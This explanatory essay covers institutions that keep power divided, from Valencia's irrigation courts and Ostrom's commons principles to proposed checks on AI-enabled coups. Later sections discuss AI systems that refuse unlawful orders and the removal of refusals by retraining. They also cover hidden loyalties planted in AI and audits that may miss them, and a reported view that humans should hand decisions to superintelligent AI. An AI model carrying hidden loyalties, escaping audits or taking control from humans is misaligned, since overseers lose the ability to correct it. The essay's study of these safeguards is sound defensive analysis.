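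Water caused conflict in Valencia, on Spain's dry eastern coast. Eighty-four farmers who used two of its canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve rules for sharing water and electing officials. Farmers on each canal still elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land that the canal serves. Syndics from seven canals meet as a court every Thursday outside the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers and decide at once. The syndic whose canal is involved does not judge the case.

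In normal conditions, a farmer takes as much water as he needs when his turn comes. The next farmer in line has good reason to watch him, and both can see whether the canal guards are doing their job. Records of fines from nearby Castellón show how well such a system could work. Ostrom estimates that farmers there had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water in the fifteenth century, while the records show about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8%. Even if guards missed three-quarters of the thefts, farmers did not steal about 97% of the times they could have.

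All these communities belonged to larger states, and Valencia's farmers lived under kings and later a dictator. The commons show that people can share power for hundreds of years over things that matter a great deal to them, but sharing control of a pasture or canal did not let its users choose who governed the country.

### Testing Ostrom's principles

The rules varied from place to place, so Ostrom looked for general principles behind them and found eight. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles on 77 cases that included failures and successes. They split each of three principles into two parts. The table shows how often each feature was present, leaving out cases with too little information.

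| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules of use suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
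| 4a. Someone monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The state lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Smaller groups work within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

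Monitors who answered to the users were present in 93% of successful cases but only 11% of failed ones. This is encouraging for divided power, though only nine of the cases were failures. In Nepal, for example, villagers who hired and paid their own forest guards made sure the guards did their job. In another forest, where the local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them and people began to cut too much timber.

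Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the cases with a stricter definition of success, which required users to avoid serious conflict as well as protect the resource. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the 11 features, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. Every community with ten or more succeeded. Any single feature was a poor predictor of success, because success depended on combinations of features.

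Neither study proves that the principles cause success. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to write good rules and to protect its forest. Causation can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Critics also point out that powerful local people can take over a village assembly that looks democratic on paper.

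### What survivors can and cannot prove

One long-lived example is enough to refute the claim that divided power always collapses into rule by one person. Venice limited the power of its doges for more than 600 years, and the Swiss have had no single ruler of their own since 1291. Foreign armies ended the Venetian republic and the old Swiss Confederation. Divided power may always end eventually, but nearly all dictatorships have ended too, usually much sooner.

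Survivors are much weaker evidence about why divided power lasts, because some institutions survive by luck. Suppose 50 republics each had a 0.5% chance of falling every year. About two would last 625 years, as Venice did after 1172, even if their institutions were no better than the others'.

Many republics did fall to one ruler. In the twelfth century most cities in northern and central Italy governed themselves through councils and elected officials. Over the next three centuries most of them came under the control of single families, including the Visconti in Milan, the Este in Ferrara and the Medici in Florence. In several cities the citizens accepted a lord because they were tired of fighting between factions. Venice was an exception, so anyone who studied it alone would greatly underestimate how often divided power fails.

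Comparing Venice with Iceland suggests one reason for the difference. Wealth and power became concentrated in a few families in both places, but Venice's families shared a treasury, a navy and offices that none could run alone. Iceland's chieftains had no common government that could restrain the strongest of them, and each could raise his own fighters. Two cases can't settle the question, but they fit the view that power stays divided among a group of powerful people only if each can stop the others from acting alone.

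All these societies also relied on human soldiers, officials and workers. Their survival shows that divided power could last under those conditions, but does not prove that it can withstand every new technology.

### Did early societies choose how to govern themselves?

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that early people experimented with many kinds of government and sometimes deliberately rejected rulers. They dispute the common account that people lived in small, equal bands until farming and cities forced them to accept rulers.

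Some of their best evidence comes from societies that changed their form of government with the seasons. On the North American Great Plains, nations such as the Cheyenne and Lakota appointed a police force for the great bison hunts. It could whip people or destroy their property if they endangered the hunt, but it lost these powers when the season ended. The duty also rotated among groups, so those who gave orders one year might have to take them the next.

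Graeber and Wengrow also describe large settlements with little sign of kings. Around 4000 BC, people in what is now Ukraine built settlements covering hundreds of hectares, where archaeologists have found no palaces or royal tombs. At Teotihuacan in Mexico, builders stopped making great pyramids around AD 300 and began building comfortable stone apartments for most of the city's people.

Graeber and Wengrow identify three basic freedoms that people in many early societies had: to move away, to disobey orders, and to create new forms of social life. They ask why people later got stuck with permanent rulers, but offer only tentative answers.

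Critics have accepted the variety of early societies more readily than the book's conclusions about them. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objected that a lack of evidence for rulers in an ancient city is poor evidence that it had none. A ruler may leave no palace, and people without writing left no written record of their political ideas. The historian Walter Scheidel argued that the book gives too much weight to choice and too little to material conditions such as farming, which help explain why states with rulers spread across most of the world.

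Both the book and its critics could be largely right. People may have had a real choice of government while they could leave or refuse, and then lost much of that choice when stronger states surrounded them. The seasonal police show that people have given some members of their society the power to use force and then taken it back, year after year. They are the most useful example because observers recorded them, whereas archaeologists have to infer the politics of the ancient cities from their ruins.

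### Conditions that recur

Five conditions appear repeatedly in the societies that kept power divided, although few of them had all five. The table gives rough judgements.

| Condition | Venice | Switzerland | Iceland | Haudenosaunee | Village commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed members | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ability to leave | No | Partly | Until about 1200 | Yes | Partly |
| Rulers who need cooperation | Yes | Yes | Until about 1200 | Yes | Yes |
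| Mutual vetoes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | In some villages |
| Affordable monitoring of officials | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Arms protected the Swiss because people in different cantons used them together, which fits Weingast's theory of mutual defence. Icelandic farmers were also armed, but they fought for rival chieftains. Venice relied heavily on hired soldiers and took care to keep their commanders out of politics. Workers from the state shipyard guarded the Great Council while it met.

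The ability to leave limits power only if people have somewhere better to go. It restrained Iceland's chieftains as long as farmers could find another chieftain nearby. In most village commons, a farmer could leave only by giving up valuable land, so people had more reason to stay and argue about the rules.

In every case where divided power lasted, rulers needed cooperation they could not easily compel. A doge could not govern without his fellow nobles, and a Haudenosaunee chief could not send anyone to war against their will. Automation may threaten this condition more than any other, since it holds only while rulers have no cheap substitute for people.

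Mutual vetoes can fail by being too strong as well as too weak. From 1652, any one member of Poland's parliament could end its session and cancel everything it had passed. Russia and Prussia learned to bribe members to do this. No Polish parliament passed a law between 1736 and 1763, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided all of Poland among themselves. Venice required seven votes out of nine, so it took three men to block a choice, and bribing one was not enough.

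Monitoring took little extra effort, mainly because people could watch their officials in the course of ordinary life. Valencia's farmers were already at the canal when the guards came past, and they could vote out a syndic who shared the water unfairly. A country of millions needs auditors, courts and journalists to do this. They cost more, and a government can pressure them far more easily than it can pressure a whole village.

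## What can keep power divided when machines watch and fight?

If machines took over fighting, work and surveillance, some of the conditions that kept power divided in Venice, the Swiss cantons and elsewhere would weaken far more than others.

If machines did the watching and fighting, a ruler's need for cooperation would weaken more than any other check on power. Societies would have to deliberately build the checks they used to get as a by-product of ordinary work.

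Privately owned rifles would do little against an automated army, although cheap drones might give rebels some chance. Who could command the machines would matter more. A region or parliament with its own forces could still resist a would-be dictator, much as the Swiss cantons did.

People could still escape a bad government by leaving, but only if cameras and identity checks did not stop them at the border and another country would take them. Under a world government they would have nowhere to go.

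Mutual vetoes could survive, and software might strengthen them. A weapon can stay locked until several officials have each entered a key, and the lock, unlike a human guard, cannot be bribed or threatened. But a ruler who controls the programmers could have them remove the lock.

AI might make it easier for citizens to monitor officials. A system that read every contract and court record in a country could let millions of people keep watch, as Valencia's farmers did by standing beside the canal. Governments would have to open their records first. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) reports that legislators learned only from leaks that secret systems were scoring Dutch welfare claimants and American air travellers.

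### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and the most direct way to preserve that check when machines replace them is to build machines that also refuse. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Developers could put such rules in a model spec, a document that describes how an AI system should behave and guides its training. Governments could put them in contracts or laws, which take longer to agree but are harder to abandon than a company's internal policy.

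The law may be unclear when it matters most. If a president declares an election fraudulent and a court disagrees, the machine has to decide whose orders are lawful. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal, such as giving an AI system a hidden loyalty. Others look innocent on their own. For example, searching a network for weaknesses is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep records of how people use their systems and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions.

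Refusals are also easy to remove. Technical staff often retrain models during research, and any retraining could remove the safeguards. Developers could require several people to approve access to an unguarded model, but strict controls slow ordinary work, which gives an ambitious leader a respectable reason to drop them. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It hopes cheap and popular ones would be awkward to scrap, and that some leaders would never consider a coup if no easy opportunity arose.

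### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic disputed whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let the Pentagon use the company's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democracy and that current AI is too unreliable for such weapons.

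The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use a law meant for essential goods to force the company to remove its restrictions. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in either use and said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. In his statement, Amodei disputes that the law offers much protection, because the government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant.

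The Pentagon applied the label in March under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August a judge in California permanently blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government urged the court in November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it.

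According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence before the appeals court included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant. Their reasoning matters beyond Anthropic because a machine that can refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse orders its users think are lawful, and the ruling lets the Pentagon treat that possibility as a security risk.

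The government has a reasonable case too. Soldiers could die if a system stopped working during an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Arab News' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* reports the Pentagon's view that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Anthropic replies that its exceptions concern broad kinds of use, not decisions in particular operations. Congress could answer much of the government's objection by writing the limits into law. They would then bind every supplier and have the authority of elected representatives.

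### Several suppliers and several states

Buying military AI from several developers can make hidden betrayal harder, but it can also make open refusal less effective. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy from several independent developers, so that nobody can control the whole army through secret loyalties in one developer's AI. But Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI, because the Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

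Suppose there are four suppliers, and each independently has a 50% chance of cooperating with an abuse of power. A government that needs only one of them, for example to search photographs of protesters, has a 94% chance of finding a willing supplier. If each supplier instead made a quarter of an army's robots and a coup needed three-quarters of them, the chance that enough suppliers would cooperate would be only 31%. The protection would be weaker than this if all four feared the same government or copied the same flawed software.

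Forethought also proposes spreading control among countries, either by treaty or by supporting AI and chip industries in several places. It cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against third parties without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 but lost this veto in 1948. Rival states can also offer refuge to one another's dissidents, though rivalry gives each a reason to automate its army quickly.

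### Sharing the strongest systems

Forethought recommends wide access to AI that gives strategic advice, so that no small group has the strongest AI to itself. It recommends more limited access to dangerous abilities. People who protect critical computer systems would get the best hacking tools first, and several government bodies would oversee military AI, which the public couldn't use.

The opposing worry is that each additional user could misuse a dangerous system or let someone steal it. Bostrom imagines an extreme case, a bomb made from household materials, where sharing the capability with everyone would be a disaster. Forethought accepts this danger but considers sole control by one person or group the worst arrangement. Keeping a capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can get past the restrictions, because whoever did would have sole control.

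One way to reduce both dangers is to share the power to refuse without letting anyone act alone. Suppose ten officials control a dangerous system. Each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order and a 10% chance of rejecting a legitimate one, independently of the others.

| Officials who must approve | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
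| 3 | 7% | About 1 in 3 million |
| 5 | About 1 in 600 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Requiring approval from five of the ten officials avoids most abuses without the paralysis that ruined Poland's parliament. But the figures are of little use if one president appoints all ten, because the officials would no longer decide independently.

Cryptography can enforce a rule that several officials must act together to unlock a system. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a point on a curve, and each official holds a different point on the same curve. If the curve's equation has five unknown numbers, any five officials can combine their points to work out the key, but four can learn nothing about it. The method protects a locked system but cannot control a copy that someone has already taken.

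### Audits for hidden loyalties

Behavioural tests can miss an AI system's secret loyalty, so Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the system's inner workings, its training data and its training code, including the code's change history. Instilling a hidden loyalty may need unusual training methods, which would be easier to spot in those records than in the finished system's answers.

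Developers can also make hidden loyalties harder to plant by dividing the work among separate teams and having several people review every piece of code. After training, they can compute a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the model, and store it in several safe places. If a later fingerprint matches the stored one, nobody has tampered with the model since, but this check cannot detect a loyalty planted before the first fingerprint.

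These methods have to work against a company's own executives, who normally decide how much access auditors get. A company far ahead of its rivals might also know how to hide a loyalty in ways no outsider could recognise. If the company used its own AI to help with the audit, that AI might share the loyalty. Forethought therefore advises against merging a country's AI developers into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

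### Safeguards that exist only on paper

*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems that governments have used or tested. In most of them, the safeguards were weak, easy to ignore or missing.

| System | Purpose | Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, Israel | Recommending military targets in Gaza | The army says analysts check each target | Journalists found that analysts spent about 20 seconds checking that a target was male |
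| Flock, United States | Reading car number plates | Police must record why they search | Many of the recorded reasons are too vague to audit |
| Face-recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding wanted people in crowds | A patchwork of recommendations | Police operators have wide discretion |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, China | Flagging suspects in Xinjiang | Little public information | Arbitrary signs of suspicion led to mass detention |
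| Sfera, Russia | Paying fares on the Moscow metro by face | A law on biometric data | The law exempts police, who had used the system to detain 141 protesters by 2022 |
| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Finding welfare fraud in Amsterdam | A published trial and outside audits | The city dropped the system |

Amsterdam's system is the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally dismantled. They could justify stopping it because audits found bias and the trial showed that it performed worse than the city's existing method. Its poor performance made this an easy case, since a system that accurately identified a government's critics would pass the same performance test. Six cases also cannot show how often safeguards fail in general.

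### Courts, councils and cameras

Courts can object to a surveillance system even when it works. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police used face recognition to identify him and later to find and arrest him. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* that this had violated his rights to private life and free expression. The court explained that such arrests can frighten others out of protesting, and that police need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially if they scan faces live.

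Glukhin won, but the ruling had little power over Russia, which had already left the human rights convention that the court enforces. The court also demanded only rules and safeguards for face recognition, not a ban, as Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia*.

Britain remains in the convention, and its police are using live face recognition more widely. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the London police's policy on the technology (CMS, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*). The system had mistaken one of the claimants for his brother. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports that there is still no legislation governing the technology and that police first used it at a protest in May. Police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in two years and made 117 arrests, about one for every 19,000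 scans.

Some police forces have limited their own surveillance. Clearview AI sells software that searches billions of photographs taken from websites. By 2020 the Los Angeles and Chicago police and many Canadian forces had refused to use it, according to The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI*. But Canada's national police, the RCMP, stopped using it only when Clearview left the country. IT World Canada's *Clearview AI cancels contract with RCMP* attributes the departure to months of pressure from privacy regulators. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada later found that the RCMP had broken the law, but the RCMP disagreed.

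Clearview found other customers, and Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* records a $9.2 million contract with the US immigration enforcement agency in September 2025. One police force's restraint can therefore protect its own residents but do little to stop the technology from spreading. It may not protect those residents either if the force can use another agency's system. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, reports that Milwaukee's police had been asking other agencies to run searches for them, and suspended the practice in February 2026 after hours of public criticism.

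San Diego shows that voters can curb police surveillance, but also that a surveillance system is hard to undo. In November 2026 the city council unanimously withdrew police permission to use Flock's number-plate readers, five months after most members had voted to keep them. This followed news that police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Police deny any misuse. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the cameras will stay up until the city and the company agree on their removal, and that the council let police keep dozens of other surveillance tools. A yearly review made the reversal easier, but the council would not have changed course if its members had no reason to care what residents thought.

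### Data for sale, encryption and disguise

Governments can learn a great deal about people without cameras of their own. In the United States, a legal doctrine from the 1970s lets them obtain, without a warrant, information that people have willingly given to companies, but they once struggled to analyse it all. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, the only result the agency could show for billions of dollars was the discovery of one $8,500 donation to a terrorist group. Ball argues that existing AI can now connect such records, so only policy and budgets prevent pervasive surveillance.

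If buying personal data were banned, police would have to persuade a judge before they could see it. But such bans often have a large gap, which Barez and colleagues call the "security exception". The European Union's AI law, for instance, exempts national security. The researchers therefore want technical protections that work even where the law is weak.

Differential privacy adds random errors to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person. Suppose a survey asks people whether they oppose the government. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. An opponent therefore says yes three-quarters of the time, and anyone else says yes one-quarter of the time. If 1% of people are opponents, about 25.5% will say yes, and the surveyor can work out the 1% from that. But someone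 who says yes has only about a 3% chance of being an opponent.

A method has differential privacy at level ε if changing one person's data can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε. Here the factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the results less accurate. But a government that wants to find its opponents will not choose such a method.

People can encrypt messages without the government's help. Encryption hides what they write from anyone who intercepts it, but not from an informer in the group, and Ball warns that AI personas could join protesters' chats in large numbers. Barez and colleagues also suggest software that subtly alters photographs or disguises faces from cameras. Such software may stop working when recognition software improves, and a government can ban it, but Barez and colleagues argue that even partial protection makes repression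 more expensive and that cheap tools have helped citizens before.

### Giving up control willingly

All these safeguards assume that people want to keep their power. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued publicly for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

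Handing decisions to a superintelligent system might produce better ones than people make, but people who could not take the power back would be unable to correct a mistake. Amodei's distinction helps with a single car but becomes less clear as tasks add up. A ministry might let AI draft its budget, rank benefit claims and schedule inspections, and describe each as a task. After twenty years it might have no staff who could do the work themselves, and its legal right to switch the AI off would then be of little use.

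On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight and independent checks. Such an agreement could help prevent rule by machines. But a dictator with an obedient robot army would also be a human in control of AI, so the agreement would do nothing to prevent a dictatorship unless it also required that several people control the most powerful systems and that others be able to remove those people.
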